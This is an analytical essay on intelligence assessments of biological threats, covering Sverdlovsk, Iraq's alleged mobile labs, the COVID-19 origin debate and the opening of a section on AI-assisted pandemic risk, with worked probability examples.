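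Moscow may also have acted on a false estimate of American work on biological weapons. In the late 1960s the American government ran a deception campaign implying that it had a secret biological weapons programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* summarises a 2012 history by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who think the campaign may have strengthened a Soviet belief that the Americans had never ended their programme. In Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), they add that this belief may have led to a massive expansion of Soviet work on anthrax.

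### The deaths at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, anthrax, a disease that people usually catch from infected livestock, killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk, a closed city in the Urals. The story reached the West in October through a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) collects the American documents that followed. Analysts re-examined satellite images and intercepts from the spring and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, a military site they already suspected. They also found that the Soviet defence minister had visited. In October the CIA still thought the evidence was too weak to blame the outbreak on a weapons accident.

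Most agencies were much surer five months later. In March 1980 the Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* concluded that there was a "high probability" that the site still had an active biological warfare programme. The State Department agreed that the accident had involved weapons stocks but dissented because it saw too little evidence of current production.

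The majority relied partly on a guess based on another guess. The committee argued that an accident with so many victims must have released more anthrax than defensive research would need, but the number of victims came largely from rumour, and estimates became less accurate with time. The CIA's first report had passed on an émigré's figure of 40 to 60 deaths, which was nearly right. By the autumn of 1980 the Air Force was recording estimates of 200 to 2,000, and in 1981 an Army paper argued that tens of kilograms of spores must have escaped to kill so many. Early reports also wrongly described an explosion, whereas people from the Soviet programme later said that maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter.

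### Why the tainted-meat account persuaded some scientists

Soviet officials said the victims had eaten or handled infected meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned for a ban on biological weapons, reviewed the American evidence at the CIA's request and was not convinced. Because the deaths had continued for nearly two months, and analysts thought inhaled anthrax would kill much sooner, they supposed that airborne spores had caused the early deaths and contaminated meat the later ones. Meselson doubted the sources because he saw no sign of intestinal anthrax in the reports, which were mostly second-hand accounts from Soviet doctors. An American professor who had been living in the city told him of nothing unusual.

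Meselson had another reason for distrust. In 1982 the CIA had endorsed the charge that Soviet allies were using a poison called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia. He helped show that the charge was unfounded and the samples were bee droppings.

The Soviet account also fitted much of what outsiders could check. Anthrax had circulated among livestock in the region since before 1917, and vets had reported animal deaths before doctors reported human ones. Meselson questioned Soviet physicians in Moscow in 1986, and in April 1988 some of them presented their data in three American cities. They described 96 cases, 79 intestinal and 17 of the skin, with 64 deaths. Meselson called the explanation "completely plausible and consistent" with what scientists knew of the disease, and in 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it. State Department officials had complained in 1986 that he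 did not ask the Soviets hard questions, but he kept asking for permission to investigate in the city.

### Two defectors and a map of the victims

Pasechnik, who had directed one of Biopreparat's four main research institutes, defected in October 1989 while attending a scientific conference. According to FAS, he revealed a programme ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, defected in the autumn of 1992 and provided details from his more senior position.

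Western agencies were right that Moscow was breaking the treaty, and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) said so publicly in 1986. But for over 14 years after the treaty came into force, they missed most of the programme, including much of its civilian half. Nobody used the weapons in that time, but because the warning came late, governments lost years in which they could have put pressure on Moscow and prepared in case pressure failed.

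Boris Yeltsin, who was the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, told President George H. W. Bush in February 1992 that the deaths came from an accident at a weapons site. He later said that the leadership had ordered the production facilities scrapped, but the laboratories had moved to another region. So the State Department may have been right in 1980 to doubt that production was still under way at Compound 19, while the programme continued elsewhere.

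Meselson's team finally worked in the city in June 1992 and August 1993. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team used a government list of 68 dead, drawn up to compensate families, along with gravestones, household interviews and pathologists' notes from 42 autopsies. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) maps where 66 patients had probably been in the daytime during the week of 2 April. Sixty of these locations were in a narrow strip about 4 kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died in six villages further along the same line, the farthest about 50 kilometres away.

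Several patients neither lived nor worked near the strip, but five of them had attended army reserve classes there that began on Monday 2 April. Airport weather reports, which the team obtained from an archive in Colorado, showed the wind blowing along the strip for most of that day and almost never again that month. Bad meat would have sickened people wherever they ate it, with no relation to the wind. Studies from the 1950s had shown that inhaled anthrax can take weeks to cause illness, which explained why the deaths were spread over a long period.

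Meselson thus came to agree with the agencies about the cause. He still estimated that a gram or less had been released, an amount small enough to have come from defensive research, while American weapons experts still insisted that it was kilograms. By then, Yeltsin and the defectors had already settled whether the Soviet Union had broken the treaty, regardless of how much was released.

### From "probably" to "has" in Iraq

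American analysts had underestimated Iraq too. Before the 1991 Gulf War they thought it might have produced up to 1,000 litres of biological agent. In 1995 United Nations inspectors confronted Iraqi officials with records of imports too large for any civilian use in the country. Saddam Hussein's son-in-law then defected, and Iraq admitted to producing about thirty times the analysts' upper estimate. Inspectors supervised the destruction of the main plant in 1996 and left in 1998. After they left, the CIA had no source of its own in Iraq reporting on these weapons.

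In early 2000, an Iraqi chemical engineer told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile laboratories. The Iraq Survey Group's *ISG Investigation of Iraq's Reported Mobile Biological Warfare Agent Production Capability* (2004) reports that he claimed there were seven units, three of which had begun production. The Germans would not let Americans question the man, code-named Curveball, but passed summaries of what he said to the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which circulated almost 100 reports by September 2001. DIA officers regarded themselves as a "conduit" and did not try to check whether he was honest.

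In 2005 a commission that President George W. Bush had appointed to study the failure traced what happened to those reports. It is often called the WMD Commission, or the Silberman-Robb Commission after its two chairmen. The wording below comes from its *Case Study*. A National Intelligence Estimate is the intelligence community's joint judgement on a subject.

| Date | Who made the judgement | Wording on Iraq |
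|---|---|---|
| 1999 | National Intelligence Estimate | "probably continuing work" on biological agents |
| December 2000 | Special intelligence report | "credible reporting from a single source suggests" production, which "we cannot confirm" |
| October 2001 | CIA weapons analysts | Iraq "continues to produce" at least three agents |
| September 2002 | CIA director George Tenet, to senators | "we know" Iraq has mobile production units |
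| October 2002 | National Intelligence Estimate | Iraq "has" biological weapons, with "high confidence" |

Curveball's main run of reports ended in September 2001. The wording of intelligence assessments on Iraq's biological weapons kept getting firmer for another year, although other sources added only a few weak reports.

### How the uncertainty dropped out

The October 2002 estimate described Curveball as a defector whom the US intelligence community deemed "credible". The analysts meant that the machinery he described was technically plausible, but a minister would take the word to mean that he was reliable. The estimate also attributed its claims about the mobile laboratories to multiple sources. Besides Curveball there were three, each with a single report. One, an asylum seeker, later retracted his story. Another had been introduced by the exiled Iraqi National Congress. The Defense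 Intelligence Agency labelled him a fabricator in May 2002 but did not withdraw his report, and analysts were using it again by July.

The exiles' story may have started with the inspectors. *Iraq's Biowar Labs Mystery Solved* (2006), which draws on Leitenberg's research, suggests that the inspector Scott Ritter shared a suspicion about mobile laboratories with the exiles' leader, Ahmed Chalabi, in 1998. If so, the Congress's report would have repeated that suspicion. This is conjecture, and the CIA found no link between Curveball and the exiles.

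Analysts also counted their own work as confirmation. A CIA memo of December 2002 gave as one reason to believe Curveball that American contractors had replicated his design and "it works". *A Postscript on Mobile Iraqi BW Labs* (Aftergood, 2006) reports Leitenberg's finding that the contractors had apparently produced only drawings. Sound drawings would show only the undisputed point that such a laboratory could exist.

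The error then spread to chemical weapons. A senior analyst told the commission that he and his colleagues had been moving towards the view that Iraq had little chemical programme, until Curveball's reports changed their minds. They reasoned that if Iraq was hiding biological weapons, it was probably hiding chemical ones too. They also saw increasing activity at ammunition depots in satellite images, and concluded that Iraq had added much of its supposed chemical stockpile within the past year. But the IC had more than doubled its photography of suspected weapons sites in 2001 and 2002, and the analysts did not know how far coverage had grown. Much of the apparent increase in activity may have come from the additional photography.

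The commission called this habit "layering". Suppose, with invented figures, that there was a 70% chance that Curveball was honest, an 80% chance that the units had made agent if he was, and an 80% chance that Iraq still held biological weapons if they had. Together these give a 45% chance that all three were true. If a chemical analyst then reasons that a country with biological weapons is 80% likely to have chemical ones, the chance of chemical weapons by this chain of reasoning is only 36%. Iraq might have had weapons by some other route, so the true total would be higher. But an analyst who treats the earlier steps as certain will report 80% at each later step.

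In April and May 2003, after the invasion, troops found two trailers that the CIA called probable mobile production plants. When officials showed Curveball photographs, he said parts of the trailers resembled the ones he had described, so the trailers and his account appeared to corroborate each other. The Iraq Survey Group, which led the search for weapons, concluded that the trailers were almost certainly for making hydrogen. It also found that Iraq had destroyed its weapons stocks in 1991 or soon after, and found no direct evidence of biological work for military purposes after 1996.

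Curveball's former supervisors said he had lost his job in 1995. Travel records showed that he was outside Iraq in 1998, when he claimed he was present at a fatal accident during production. The CIA first questioned him in March 2004 and withdrew his reports in May, more than a year after the war began. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'*, analysts who had pressed the agency to admit the mistake lost their posts.

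### Doubts that did not reach the readers

Officials had grounds for suspicion almost from the start. In May 2000 an American officer briefly met Curveball and noticed that he had a hangover and spoke excellent English, though the Germans had said he spoke none. In 2001 satellite images showed a wall across the path his trailers supposedly used. In April 2002 another foreign intelligence service wrote that it believed much of his story but that he sometimes behaved like a typical fabricator. According to a CIA division chief, a German official told him over lunch that autumn that Curveball had had a breakdown and might be inventing things. The division chief thought little of it at the time because he assumed there must be other evidence.

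One of his officers argued at a CIA meeting on 19 December 2002 that nobody should rely on Curveball. A weapons analyst answered that Curveball's information was detailed and technically accurate, and she prevailed. The doubts became milder when they were written down and as they moved up the agency. Secretary of State Colin Powell, who was trying to remove weak claims from his February 2003 speech to the United Nations, never heard them. The division chief said he had warned both Tenet and Tenet's deputy. The deputy told the commission that he remembered no such conversation. Tenet denied that Curveball had come up and said he had heard of no concerns until well after the main fighting ended.

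German officials later told Drogin and Goetz of the Los Angeles Times that Curveball never claimed to have made germ weapons or seen anyone make them. That is hard to reconcile with the accident story in the commission's account, and by then the Germans had their own reputation to protect.

Analysts explained the wall away as a possible Iraqi trick. A CIA memo for a senior policymaker explained away failed searches in the same way, saying that "years of fruitless searches" by inspectors "indicate they are well hidden". This breaks a basic rule of probability. If finding a laboratory would raise the chance that laboratories exist, then searching and not finding one must lower it. Good hiding makes the drop smaller, but a failed search still cannot raise the chance. Suppose there is a 50% chance that laboratories exist, and a search has a 20% chance of finding one if they do. One failed search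 lowers the chance that they exist to 44%, and four independent failed searches lower it to 29%.

### Similar reasoning with opposite results

In both cases analysts took secrecy as a sign of guilt. They were right about Moscow's silence over the outbreak in 1980 but wrong in 2002 about Baghdad's evasions, which arose because Saddam Hussein wanted relief from sanctions and also wanted his enemies to think him strong. Secrecy was weak evidence both times, but at Sverdlovsk there were also deaths, on known dates and near a known site, that any explanation had to fit, whereas there was no such event against which to check the claims about Iraq's mobile laboratories.

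Meselson had learned from yellow rain to distrust American accusations, while CIA analysts had learned from the Gulf War to distrust Iraqi denials and began to demand proof that Iraq had no weapons. Both took a sound lesson too far. As war approached in 2002, analysts leaned further towards the worst case because American troops might soon face the weapons. The commission found no evidence that politicians had pressed analysts to change their judgements, but an Energy Department official told it that his department "didn't want to come out before the war" against the view that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

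Both cases also depended on a few people's word. Meselson and the CIA's weapons analysts made much the same mistake. They tested whether a story was technically plausible but gave too little weight to whether the person telling it might be lying. A government with trained doctors can invent a plausible account of an epidemic, and a chemical engineer can do the same for a laboratory. Pasechnik was a better source than Curveball because he had run an institute. Alibek later confirmed Pasechnik's account, Yeltsin admitted the programme, and in 1995 an American team visited a former anthrax plant in Kazakhstan.

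The agencies handled dissent better in 1980 than in 2002. The 1980 assessment included the State Department's objection and attributed it to the department, while doubts about Curveball stayed in emails and conversations. These cases do not show that dissenters are usually right. Meselson was the best-known dissenter on Sverdlovsk, and a government that deferred to him in 1988 would have accepted the false Soviet explanation.

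### Which reforms help with which error

Most of the remedies in the commission's case study are meant to stop agencies from reporting programmes that do not exist. The commission wanted collectors to test their sources, and agencies to attach a warning to every report from a known fabricator. It also wanted analysts to state when a judgement rests on one person, and to carry the doubts in each estimate into the next. Directive 203 has since made some of these practices compulsory. They would probably have weakened the claim about mobile laboratories, but they would not have revealed Biopreparat, because the agencies had too few reports about it to check.

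Finding a hidden programme takes more access, through defectors, inspectors, and scientists who can tell an ordinary purchase from an odd one. More access also brings in more false stories. According to the commission, the promotion system made this worse by rewarding case officers for the number of sources they recruited rather than the quality of those sources.

Requiring stricter proof makes an agency more likely to miss real programmes. Suppose that 100 countries are suspected of having a programme and 10 of them do. An insider reports a programme in 60% of the countries that have one and, through lies or errors, in 10% of those that don't. An agency that believes any single insider will find six real programmes and accuse nine innocent countries. If it requires reports from two independent insiders, it will find about four real programmes and accuse about one innocent country. That rule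 would have excluded Curveball's claims about Iraq, but it would also have excluded Pasechnik's account of the Soviet programme until Alibek arrived three years later.

Agencies can also overestimate a threat after missing an earlier one. American agencies missed much of Iraq's weapons work before 1991, resolved not to be fooled again, and lowered their standard of proof so far that they accepted a fabricator's claims. The commission saw a similar danger in teams set up to challenge the majority view. It wanted them to argue for the less alarming view as well as the more alarming one, and criticised the "Team B" exercise of the 1970s for arguing only the harder line.

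Better evidence can reduce both errors at once. Records of imports that exceeded any civilian need exposed Iraq's old programme in 1995, and the map of victims ruled out bad meat as the cause of the Sverdlovsk outbreak. Both came from people who could go to the country and ask questions, which intelligence agencies usually cannot do. Where nobody can go, one defector's unchecked account is enough reason to demand inspections or fund vaccine research, but a poor reason to invade. Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote in 2012 that outsiders still did not know what was happening inside three Russian defence ministry laboratories, so an analyst assessing them could make either mistake.

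## COVID-19: pandemic warnings and the search for the virus's origin

In early 2020, American intelligence agencies had to warn that an outbreak in the Chinese city of Wuhan might become a pandemic. Later they had to judge whether the virus that causes COVID-19 came from an animal or a laboratory. They had given a usable warning by late January 2020, but almost seven years later they still disagree about the origin. They would face the same question, with more at stake, if someone released an engineered virus.

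### General warnings before 2020

General warnings of a pandemic were plentiful. In 2008 the National Intelligence Council (NIC), which drafts the intelligence community's joint judgements, described in *Global Trends 2025* a deadly new respiratory illness that might start in a place like China or Southeast Asia, where many people live close to animals. It considered bird flu the likeliest cause and a SARS coronavirus another candidate. (ODNI has since closed the office behind the series.)

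ODNI's yearly threat assessments to Congress also briefly covered disease. *ODNI 2024 Annual Threat Assessment*, a post on the FluTrackers health forum, reproduces the only passage in the 2019 edition that used the word "pandemic". In it, ODNI predicted that crowded cities, travel and human settlement in wild areas would make outbreaks more frequent, and that the United States would remain vulnerable to the next one. The passage gave no probability and named no action, so it was of little use to an official drawing up a budget.

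Health officials came closer to a specific warning. In 2019 the Department of Health and Human Services ran an exercise, Crimson Contagion, that simulated a new flu reaching the United States from China. The exercise showed that suppliers could not meet the demand for medical equipment in a pandemic. This was a reason to buy equipment or pay manufacturers to keep spare capacity.

Analysts could have attached a probability to the general warnings because pandemics, unlike most threats in this field, have a base rate. Adam Schiff, then chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, counted four deadly outbreaks in two decades when he introduced the committee's December 2022 review of the intelligence agencies' performance. Even a rough rate of one serious outbreak every five or ten years would have let officials compare the cost of a stockpile with the loss it might prevent. Instead, Schiff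 wrote, governments promised money after each outbreak and then lost interest.

### The warnings of early 2020

The first specific warnings came from the National Center for Medical Intelligence (NCMI), a small DIA unit in Maryland. The dates below come from Schiff's introduction.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | An NCMI analyst logs a notice from ProMED, a public outbreak-reporting service, and considers whether it warrants a pandemic warning |
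| 24 January 2020 | NCMI reports "a roughly even chance" of a global pandemic within four months |
| 29 January | The IC issues its first community-wide order to collect more intelligence on the virus |
| 30 January | The CIA begins issuing short updates |
| Early February | An article for the President's Daily Brief, the classified summary prepared for the president, concludes that containment is unlikely |
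| Mid-February | The House Intelligence Committee receives a classified briefing |
| 13 March | President Trump declares a national emergency |

The judgement of 24 January was a good warning. It included a probability and a time frame, and it was clear enough to act on. The government then had seven weeks before the emergency declaration. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic 47 days after the judgement, but one correct forecast cannot show that the unit's probabilities were generally reliable.

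The unit did this without secret intelligence. According to Fortune (2023), the committee's review found that the most useful early warnings came from public reports, diplomatic cables and medical experts, and found little sign that the agencies' most advanced collection systems produced anything valuable to policymakers. Schiff expects this to be normal, since public health authorities will almost always notice a new disease first.

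Secret collection could have helped answer the separate question of how much Chinese officials knew and were hiding. The community-wide order to look came 29 days after the analyst logged the ProMED notice. CNN (2022) reported that NCMI analysts told the committee they had grown "frustrated at the lack of clandestine collection". The unit had little influence over other agencies, and the IC had long treated disease as a "soft" subject. It is hard to know what a faster order would have achieved, because an agency cannot recruit a source in a provincial health office in two weeks. To have one in January 2020, it would have had to start years earlier, based on the general warnings.

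Schiff blames Trump for most of what followed. He writes that the intelligence warnings grew more serious every day while the White House played down the virus in public, and that Trump's later claim to have heard about it only in "a very non-threatening" way does not match the record. However, the evidence about what Trump read is indirect. The executive branch refused to give the committee the articles from the President's Daily Brief, so the committee inferred their existence and number. The committee's Democrats also produced the review themselves and had an obvious interest in its conclusion. The administration did restrict travel from China from early February, but this made less sense if containment was no longer possible, as the intelligence article concluded.

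A roughly even chance of a pandemic was high enough to justify every cheap precaution and many expensive ones. Under the cost-loss rule, buying masks and test materials would have been worthwhile at a probability of a few per cent, while closing schools might have required a much higher one. Schiff's account mentions no early assessment that matched measures to probabilities this way. Health officials and analysts would have had to do that work together, and the committee recommended closer links between them.

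The House Intelligence Committee (2022) also wanted a dedicated centre for global health security in ODNI. As an interim step, Congress had already added foreign biological threats to the work of ODNI's counterproliferation centre, which later closed. According to NBC New York's *US Should've Spied on Chinese Health Officials Who Were Hiding What They*, the committee's Democrats thought in late 2022 that the agencies still had not fixed their shortcomings.

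### What counts as a laboratory origin

ODNI's *Updated Assessment on COVID-19 Origins* separately defines several claims about the virus's origin that are often confused. It defines a laboratory-associated incident as one that happens in a biological research facility or during sampling for research. This would include a scientist catching a natural virus from a bat while collecting samples in a cave, even though nobody had altered the virus.

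A genetically engineered virus is one that someone has deliberately altered using biotechnology. Scientists can also adapt a virus by growing it repeatedly in animals or cells, so that useful random mutations build up without anyone choosing them. ODNI does not count this as genetic engineering. Calling the virus a biological weapon adds a claim about what its makers intended it for. An agency can therefore attribute the pandemic to a laboratory while believing that the virus was natural.

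The agencies agree most widely that China did not develop the virus as a weapon. They made this judgment in 2021, and ODNI (2023) reported that every agency held it. Most agencies also judged in 2021, with low confidence, that the virus was probably not engineered, while two thought there was too little evidence to say. By 2023 "almost all" agencies thought it was not engineered. They disagree mainly about whether the first infection came from ordinary contact with an animal or from research.

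### The agencies' positions from 2021 to 2026

U.S. Right to Know's *Defense Intelligence Agency considered lab leak scenario in March 2020* describes a DIA assessment, dated 27 March, that set out a detailed scenario for a laboratory origin centred on the Wuhan Institute of Virology, a civilian institute that studied bat coronaviruses. U.S. Right to Know is a campaigning research group that has sued for many of these records.

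In 2021 President Biden gave the intelligence agencies 90 days to review the virus's origin. ODNI (2021) released the main findings on 27 August and the full declassified text on 29 October. The agencies have since changed their positions as follows.

| Most likely origin | August 2021 | June 2023 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural contact with an animal | NIC and four agencies, low confidence | NIC and four agencies | NIC and four agencies |
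| Laboratory-associated incident | FBI, moderate confidence | FBI and Department of Energy | FBI, moderate confidence; Department of Energy and CIA, low confidence |
| Undecided | Three agencies | CIA and one other agency | Apparently one agency |

The last column comes from an NIC memo of 17 January 2025. U.S. Right to Know obtained a heavily redacted copy and reported on it in June 2026 in *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study*. The press had reported the CIA's low confidence in January 2025, but the memo's sentence on it stayed blacked out until ODNI released a less redacted version in November 2026. Hart's blog post *The Lab-Leak Memos*, which is strongly sympathetic to the laboratory explanation, quotes the restored sentence on the CIA's "low confidence".

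Hart correctly points out that every agency known to have changed its position has moved towards a laboratory origin, but both agencies that moved had been undecided, and none of those favouring a natural origin has publicly given it up. News reports at the time said the CIA had no new intelligence behind its change, and the memo describes the agency as choosing to "more precisely define its position". A direct order from John Ratcliffe, Trump's new CIA director, is unlikely because the memo is dated three days before Trump took office. The change still looked political because the CIA announced it under Ratcliffe, and officials may have anticipated what he wanted. The memo also records that two agencies changed their confidence in some judgements because of new reporting, but ODNI has blacked out which agencies and what the reporting was.

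The number of agencies that favor an explanation is a poor guide to whether it is true, since they mostly examined the same evidence. According to ODNI, the FBI and the Energy Department reached their shared conclusion "for different reasons". The public reports do not explain whether this means that two separate lines of evidence point to a laboratory or that neither agency found the other's argument convincing.

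The wording of ODNI's 2021 assessment makes the agencies' positions harder to interpret. It repeatedly breaks Directive 203 by giving confidence and likelihood in the same sentence, and it uses "most likely", which is not on the directive's scale. If an agency considers a laboratory accident "most likely", readers cannot tell whether it puts the probability at 51% or 80%.

Politicians have been more definite than the agencies. A Republican-led House panel concluded in December 2024 that the virus most likely came from a laboratory in Wuhan (Dillinger, 2024, *House COVID-19 panel releases final report criticizing public health response*). In June 2026 the departing Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, released documents under the title *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*. ODNI's *Press Releases 2026* (2026) called that research "now widely viewed as the source"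 of the pandemic. Neither statement announced a new judgement by any agency, and both left out the low confidence recorded in the January 2025 memo, just as the claims about Iraq had left out qualifications.

Gabbard's release accused Anthony Fauci, the former head of the government's infectious-disease institute, of influencing the intelligence assessments. A month earlier James Erdman, a CIA officer who had led ODNI's investigation of the origin, had made similar allegations to a Senate committee. According to Reason's *Whistleblower Tells Congress the CIA Illegally Spied on White House Officials Investigating* (2026), he said the CIA had suppressed its own analysts' conclusion that the virus came from a laboratory and punished those who stuck to it. He also said Fauci had chosen which scientists the agencies consulted, and that these scientists did the kind of risky experiments under suspicion.

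Proving the allegations of suppression and punishment would require records that remain secret. The complaint about the scientists is easier to believe as a general problem, because the people who best understand such experiments are often those who carry them out. The dispute over the records was continuing in late November 2026, when Kamb (2026) reported in *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records* that a retired CIA officer had challenged ODNI's claim that it could not release more of them.

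### Why the same evidence divides analysts

In June 2021 analysts from across the IC spent two days on an exercise called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, in which they marked each report as consistent or inconsistent with each explanation. They found that most reports were consistent with both a natural and a laboratory origin, and that the few that conflicted with either one were not credible. In Bayesian terms, most of the evidence had a likelihood ratio near 1, so analysts who started with different opinions had little reason to change them.

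Analysts who favour a natural origin note that hunters, farmers and traders who regularly handle animals far outnumber researchers who collect samples, and that earlier coronavirus outbreaks, including SARS, began with animals. Wuhan's markets also sold live raccoon dogs and civets, which can carry such viruses. Analysts who favour a laboratory origin point out that the first known clusters were all in Wuhan, where the Wuhan Institute of Virology brought in samples from all over China and did some coronavirus work without adequate safety precautions.

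Suppose, with invented figures, that an analyst initially considers a natural origin 20 times as likely as a laboratory one. She also thinks an outbreak is 20 times as likely to appear first in Wuhan if it came from a laboratory there than if it had a natural origin, so her final odds are even. A colleague starts from the same point but thinks the Wuhan location is only 5 times as likely under a laboratory origin, because traders also bring animals to the city and doctors elsewhere might have missed earlier cases. His final odds are 4 to 1 in favour of a natural origin. A third analyst accepts the factor of 20 but starts at only 5 to 1 in favour of a natural origin, because he has read about the institute's safety record. He ends at 4 to 1 in favour of a laboratory origin. The three reach different conclusions even though their arithmetic is correct and none of them has seen a secret report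 that the others have not.

The virus's closest known relatives in bats were in Yunnan, far from Wuhan, and proponents of either a laboratory or a natural origin can cite that fact. Researchers carried samples from Yunnan to Wuhan, but the animal trade also moves viruses long distances. The first SARS outbreak began in Guangdong, hundreds of kilometres from where scientists later found the SARS virus's nearest bat relative.

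The institute's behaviour is similarly ambiguous. ODNI judges that the institute first held the virus in late December 2019, when its staff isolated it from patients, and that Chinese officials probably did not know of the virus earlier. Analysts who favour a natural origin treat this as strong evidence. It is strong evidence that staff had not knowingly worked with the virus before then, but only weak evidence against a researcher having caught it without noticing, because the institute would not have known about that either.

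Several researchers at the institute fell ill in autumn 2019. ODNI considers this neutral evidence about the virus's origin, although many commentators have treated it as a vital clue. Some symptoms were consistent with COVID-19, but others were more typical of colds or allergies, and tests or diagnoses had linked some of the cases to other illnesses. The institute's staff later said that every employee had tested negative for antibodies. This claim would be useful if outsiders could check the blood samples, which ODNI believes the institute keeps.

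At Sverdlovsk a map of the victims settled the cause, but there was no equally reliable map of the first cases in Wuhan. Chinese authorities closed the Huanan seafood market on 1 January 2020 and made a link to the market part of their early case definition. Doctors using that definition were more likely to find patients who had been there and to miss others, a bias that the list of the dead at Sverdlovsk did not have.

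The 2021 assessment listed evidence that would help determine the virus's origin, beginning with samples and exposure histories from the earliest patients. Proof that a Wuhan laboratory had held the virus or a very close relative would also be strong evidence. American agencies were doing little to find it by October 2023, when an NIC memo quoted by Hart recorded "No specific action planned" for the first two gaps on its own list. The Energy Department had no authority to collect intelligence on the subject and depended on other agencies. In June 2025, a WHO advisory group leaned towards a natural origin but also noted that China had not provided the data the group had requested.

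### What genetic analysis can show

To check whether a virus was engineered, scientists compare its genome with those of its known relatives. They look for a piece that seems out of place, marks left by the tools that join pieces of DNA, and a known virus that could have been the starting point, or backbone. By August 2021 the agencies had found no such marks in the COVID-19 virus and no known backbone.

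The virus's closest known relative, BANAL-52, is 96.8% identical to it. The genome is about 30,000 letters long, so the two differ at roughly 950 places. ODNI thinks a direct ancestor would need to be more than 99% identical, which allows fewer than 300 differences. The institute's best-known sample, RaTG13, is 96.2% identical, so it is also too distant. Turning any known virus into this one by growing it repeatedly in a laboratory would probably have taken years.

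These comparisons rule out only the viruses that scientists have published. The institute collected eight other coronaviruses in 2015 from the mine where it had found RaTG13, and did not fully disclose them until 2021. ODNI has no indication that the institute held a closer relative of SARS-CoV-2.

Much of the public argument concerns the furin cleavage site, a short stretch of the virus's spike protein that makes infection easier. No close relative has one in that position, so some scientists suspect somebody inserted it. But more distant natural coronaviruses have such sites there, and coronaviruses often exchange pieces of their genomes. Researchers had already inserted one into the original SARS virus. The site could therefore have arisen naturally or in a laboratory.

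A capable laboratory can also engineer a virus without leaving traces. A student at the Wuhan institute showed in a 2017 dissertation that standard cloning methods left none in SARS-like viruses. This is a major reason the agencies had only low confidence that the virus was not engineered. U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab’s conditions were ripe for* describes a genomic analysis by NCMI scientists that found the escape of an engineered virus plausible. ODNI's 2021 public summary did not mention it. Calling something plausible is a weak claim, but the summary would have been more informative if it had explained why most agencies disagreed with that analysis.

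The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the IC, set up the Finding Engineering-Linked Indicators (FELIX) programme to automate this kind of search. Its teams built laboratory tests and software that look for inserted or altered DNA in many kinds of organism. In a blind test, one team's software detected inserted sequences with few false alarms. IARPA reported that a FELIX tool had compared the COVID-19 virus with other organisms and found that every region matched natural coronaviruses best. That result counts against claims that somebody had spliced in part of an unrelated virus such as HIV, but it could not exclude a virus assembled from two coronaviruses. Neither of ODNI's two main public reports on the origin cites FELIX.

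A genetic test that finds no signs of engineering does more to clear a virus of suspicion when the suspects are amateurs than when the suspect is a state laboratory, whose work is likely to be harder to detect. Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that a virus is engineered, and that a test detects 70% of engineered viruses and never raises a false alarm. If the test finds nothing, the chance falls to about 3%. If the suspected maker is skilled enough that the test would catch only 5% of its work, the chance falls only to 9.5%.

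### What a slow answer means for an engineered outbreak

The IC took about 20 months from the first known cluster to publish a divided judgement on the origin of COVID-19, and the CIA took another three and a half years to favour one explanation. A government that suspected an attack would want an answer within weeks, before deciding whether to punish anyone, and an attacker might count on the delay. A low-confidence judgement would also be a poor basis for military action, as Iraq showed.

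A deliberate release might be easier to trace in some ways. The COVID-19 virus may have infected its first victim without anybody knowing, but people have to plan an attack, and they may talk, defect or make preparations. A government vaccinating its troops against an unknown disease, for example, would be a valuable indicator. Outbreaks that began in several distant cities on the same day would also be hard to explain as natural. But a small group that released a natural-looking virus once, in a city with both a wildlife market and a virology institute, would leave much less evidence.

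Doctors can treat patients, and vaccine makers can work from a virus's genome, without knowing its origin. A government can also tighten laboratory safety without settling the argument about Wuhan, because every American agency considers a laboratory accident plausible and better precautions cost little compared with a pandemic. In practice, laboratory safety has become entangled with the argument over the virus's origin. The Trump administration ordered a policy, due by September 2025, to restrict experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, but Reason reported in May 2026 that officials had still not published it.

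The most useful evidence for attribution either predates the outbreak or has to be preserved during its first weeks. It includes records of the viruses laboratories hold, samples from the first patients and swabs from any suspected animals. A government that fears blame has good reason to withhold this evidence, so agreements to share it are easier to reach before anyone is under suspicion. Investigators will also have more suspects to consider if AI models enable people without a state laboratory to make dangerous pathogens.

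## Warning of an AI-assisted engineered pandemic

As far as is publicly known, nobody has yet caused an epidemic with a pathogen made with the help of AI, so analysts have to judge the parts of the threat separately. An attacker would need the intent to cause an epidemic, the knowledge, the materials, and enough hands-on laboratory skill to succeed. AI models mainly offer knowledge. Their uplift is how much they improve a person's success at a harmful task compared with other available means, such as a search engine.

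### What an attacker needs and who might notice

| Need | What someone could observe | Who would probably see it | Usual innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Threats, praise for past attacks, attempts to recruit helpers | Police, relatives, colleagues | Most people who make threats never act on them |
| Knowledge | Repeated attempts to get dangerous help from an AI model, especially after refusals | AI companies | Research, study or curiosity |
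| Materials | An order for a dangerous sequence, a buyer with no known laboratory, an unlabelled parcel | DNA synthesis firms, equipment sellers, customs officers | Vaccine and other medical research |
| Hands-on skill | Unexplained work in a laboratory, missing samples, an infection with no natural source | Laboratories, health services | Poor record-keeping or an ordinary accident |

If a DNA firm's customer has threatened someone, the firm does not know about the threat, and the police officer who took the complaint does not know what the customer has ordered. Health services would notice an outbreak, but by then the warning would be only tactical, and genetic analysis might not show whether the virus was engineered.

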